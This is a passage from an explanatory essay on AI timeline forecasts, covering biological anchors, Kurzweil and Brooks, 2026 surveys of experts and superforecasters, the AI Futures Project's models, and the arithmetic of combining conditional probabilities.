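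One input, the rate of algorithmic progress, now looks too slow. Epoch AI has since assumed that methods improve threefold a year, and Ho, Denain and colleagues' central estimate, which is very uncertain, is sixfold. Changing only this rate to threefold in the simplified calculation moves the date from 2041 to 2034.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, objected more fundamentally that a machine need not work like a brain, so we can't infer how much computing it will require from how much a brain uses. He is right about any single anchor. Cotra's defence is that her anchors span such a wide range that the true figure probably lies within it, but her estimate then depends heavily on how she weights them.

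The economist David Roodman's main criticism, according to the summary quoted in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, concerns this weighting, the report's "ecumenical" approach. Suppose one anchor points to 10^30 operations and another, equally credible, points to 10^36. If they are rival theories, at most one is right, and a forecaster should give half the probability to each. If they are noisy measurements of the same quantity, the forecaster should average the exponents and get 10^33, a figure that neither anchor supports by itself. Cotra treated her anchors as rival theories, which is why her range of dates is so wide.

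Epoch AI later built a similar model, the Direct Approach, which replaces the biological anchors with measurements of how language models improve as training runs grow. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the model's default settings gave a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median of 2036. Those settings extrapolate past trends and don't represent the overall views of Epoch AI's staff.

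Cotra now pays more attention to what is happening inside AI companies. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She works at METR, but she had no part in its report on the faster progress at Anthropic and had not seen the unredacted version. In six years her forecast has moved from the 2050s to possibly next year, which is a good reason not to trust any of these dates too far.

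### Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks

In his 1999 book *Robot*, Hans Moravec expected robots to reason as well as people by about 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has said since 1999 that computers will reach human level by 2029. In 2002 he bet $20,000 that by the end of 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.

Both men extrapolated the falling price of computing to estimate when a computer as fast as the brain would become affordable. Kaku used similar figures for the brain but doubted that chips would keep improving and that fast hardware would be enough. No one has yet built a mechanical mouse, which supports his second doubt more than it supports their forecasts.

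On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published a long list of predictions, many of them labelled "no earlier than" a given year. He put a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. The Los Angeles Times column by Hiltzik (2026), *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots*, quotes Brooks's comment that this is "so much harder than most people imagine". Brooks expected a robot that understands people as a six-year-old does "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050.

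These dates are lower bounds, so comparing 2048 with someone else's median would be a mistake. Brooks could expect a dog-level machine in 2090 without contradicting himself. His prediction fits easily with Kaku's forecast, since Kaku expected machines to reach the level of dogs and cats some time before that of monkeys, which he put at the end of the century.

Brooks grades his predictions every January. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) covers what he nearly got wrong and what surprised him, and adds new predictions on subjects including humanoid robots and language models. Later that year he retired the original tables, explaining in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that few dated events were left in them and that much had gone in directions nobody expected eight and a half years earlier. His forecast that the robot dog won't arrive before 2048 can't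 be confirmed until then, though an earlier arrival would prove it wrong.

### The forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in past forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI, for the survey of April and May 2026, as a system on sale to customers that meets two conditions. It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

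AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for a 50% chance of reaching it was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

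AI Impacts asked other participants when machines could take over every occupation, and their date for a 50% chance was 2098. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 56 years later. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. People probably picture different things when they hear "task" and "occupation", and many probably have no settled forecast. The occupation date is almost exactly Kaku's, but the task date gets much more publicity. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found the same pattern for previous surveys.

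AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, so they are also older than the publication date suggests. It invited nearly 20,000 published researchers and analysed 1,580 replies. The survey probably underrepresents employees of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list.

The website Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast, has two main questions with very different standards. A "weakly general" system has to pass a fairly easy Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and the Winograd schemas, and learn an old video game. The stronger question adds harder tests, including assembling a model car from its instructions, but doesn't require the system to hold a job.

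The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, gives the earliest dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading developer would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By November the group was forecasting a "superhuman AI researcher", which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary too.

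| Forecast | What has to exist | Median or expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Panel, experts | AGI as the institute defines it | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Panel, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines able to do every occupation | 2098 |
| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
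| Metaculus, July | General AI, including the model car | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, August | Automated coder | November 2027 to January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

These groups differ partly because they are forecasting different things. An automated coder, for example, might be bad at law or nursing. None of the forecasts in the table concerns a machine as capable as a particular animal, so they can be compared only with the human half of Kaku's claim.

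A small poll from October 2026 shows how loosely people hold such views. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, another 43.7% expected it within five years, and 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of the researchers thought both that AGI would take a breakthrough and that it already existed or would arrive within five years.

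### Why the AI Futures Project expects so much so soon

The group's simplest model for August starts from coding "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group, estimated uplift at 2 and assumed that companies could do without human programmers once it reached 20. He expected the excess over 1 to double every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

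Changing the inputs moves the date less than one might expect. If the true uplift in August was only 1.2, the excess has to grow from 0.2 to 19, and the date becomes May 2029. The assumption that growth stays exponential throughout matters more, and it might not hold if the programming that AI can't yet do is harder than what it has already taken over.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. They think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors.

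According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even using their most aggressive model, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

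A surprise that large could come from an error in the model or in the measurement. Lifland and colleagues attribute it mostly to the model. But the measurement relies partly on employees' opinions and on evidence that outsiders can't check, and the OpenAI data that Naam analysed point to slower progress. Zvi takes a middle position in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

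*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) is more cautious about dates. It cites tentative extrapolations that AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, but notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

### Turning the panel's answers into one probability

The panel's median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050. To get the chance of AGI by 2050, multiply the two:

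P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

The experts also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again if it arrives before 2100. Multiplying these by 0.8, the chance that it does arrive before 2100, gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. That leaves roughly 20% for 2065 to 2100 and 20% for no AGI this century. The panel therefore considers "late in this century" unlikely but plausible.

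Combining medians like this is only approximate, because the middle answer to one question may come from a different person than the middle answer to the other. Suppose the panel had three members:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Second expert | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Third expert | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

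The medians of the first two columns multiply to 40%, but the median of the experts' own probabilities is 27%. With other numbers, the product could be lower than the median instead. The institute would need each panelist's pair of answers to calculate the correct figure.

Forecasters also have to predict whether most panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, which depends on the panelists' opinions as well as the technology. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal criticises other questions to the same panel on related grounds, because predicting what share of colleagues will pick an outcome isn't the same as giving its probability. Someone who was 60% sure of rapid progress, and thought everyone would recognise it, should expect the share to be either 100% or zero.

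### Kaku's claim as a chain of conditions

Kaku's forecast has the same structure as the panel's, with more links. Machines as smart as people arrive this century if developers get enough computing power, machines acquire common sense and everything else works out. The probability of all three is

P(computing) × P(common sense, given computing) × P(everything else, given both).

Multiplying illustrative values of 90%, 70% and 50% gives 31.5%. Kaku's 2008 sentence leaves out the last factor, without which the product would be 63%.

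The 31.5% is correct only if the 70% and 50% already assume that the earlier conditions hold. People often estimate each condition separately and then multiply, which makes the product too low when the conditions tend to hold or fail together. These conditions probably do, since language models acquired much of their common sense through larger training runs, and the models' success attracted the money for more chips.

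Suppose there is a 60% chance that current learning methods will keep working for decades and a 40% chance that they will run into serious trouble. The following values average out to the same 90%, 70% and 50% as before:

| | Methods keep working | Methods run into trouble | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough computing power | 98% | 78% | 90% |
| Common sense | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| Everything else | 75% | 12.5% | 50% |
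| All three | 66% | 4% | 41% |

The chance of all three is now 41%, although the estimate for each condition hasn't changed.

The product also leaves out ways of succeeding without meeting every condition. Someone might find a method that needs very little computing, or copy a human brain without knowing how it works. If there is a 10% chance of success when at least one condition fails, the total rises by 6 percentage points to 47%. Dividing a forecast into many steps makes both problems worse and can make almost anything look unlikely. For example, ten conditions at 90% each multiply to only 35%.

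These numbers are invented, but they show which factor matters most in 2026. Computing power has grown much faster than Kaku expected, and machines now have a good deal of common sense in language. As the first two factors approach 100%, the forecast depends almost entirely on "everything else", which includes learning from experience, research judgement and, for matching animals, physical skill.

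### If computing power grows more slowly after 2030

Suppose a machine needs a million times as much training compute as the largest run of 2026. If training compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, as it has recently, developers would reach that in 2036. If limits on money and electricity slowed growth to 1.5-fold a year from 2030, they would reach it in 2050. A slowdown matters much less if the machine needs only 100 times as much compute as the 2026 run, which developers would reach before 2030.

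Many forecasters therefore think the chance of AGI arriving in any given year will be highest in the next few years and lower afterwards. In August, Eli Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. His probability takes about two and a half years to rise from 10% to 50%, compared with more than forty years to rise from 50% to 90%. This fits the view that development will either succeed while it is growing fast or take decades. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to slow, and progress to slow with it unless automated research makes up the difference.

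The training pauses of 2026 make little difference to a date decades away, but a long or industry-wide pause would delay the earliest forecast dates. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no such pause.

### How well earlier forecasts did

Experts have repeatedly underestimated how soon AI would do well on tests. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. AI reached that level in July 2025. Forecasters on the 2026 panel also underestimated progress on METR's 80% time horizon. They expected it to rise from 1.5 hours to between 3 and 4 hours by the end of the year, but METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

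Enthusiasts have more often been wrong in the other direction, by predicting advances too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent forecasts, of which five had come due by September 2026. Only the one about the Olympiad came true. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would soon replace radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site covers the "loudest" predictions, which are probably less accurate than average, and five is a very small sample. Near misses also count as failures. Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code was wrong for 2025, but at his own company the share had passed 80% by May 2026.

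The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI taking over its own development during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*), and by August it had moved to November 2027. A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction may be adjusting too little each time. Zvi makes this complaint about the November revisions, which he thinks people should have made months earlier.

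80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, finds that all five have shortened their estimates in recent years and that none is especially reliable. Experts have tended to predict too late a date for machines passing tests with clear answers, while enthusiasts have tended to predict too early a date for machines doing whole jobs or matching whole minds. Kaku's forecast is about whole minds, so machines passing many tests earlier than experts expected is weaker evidence against his date than it first appears.
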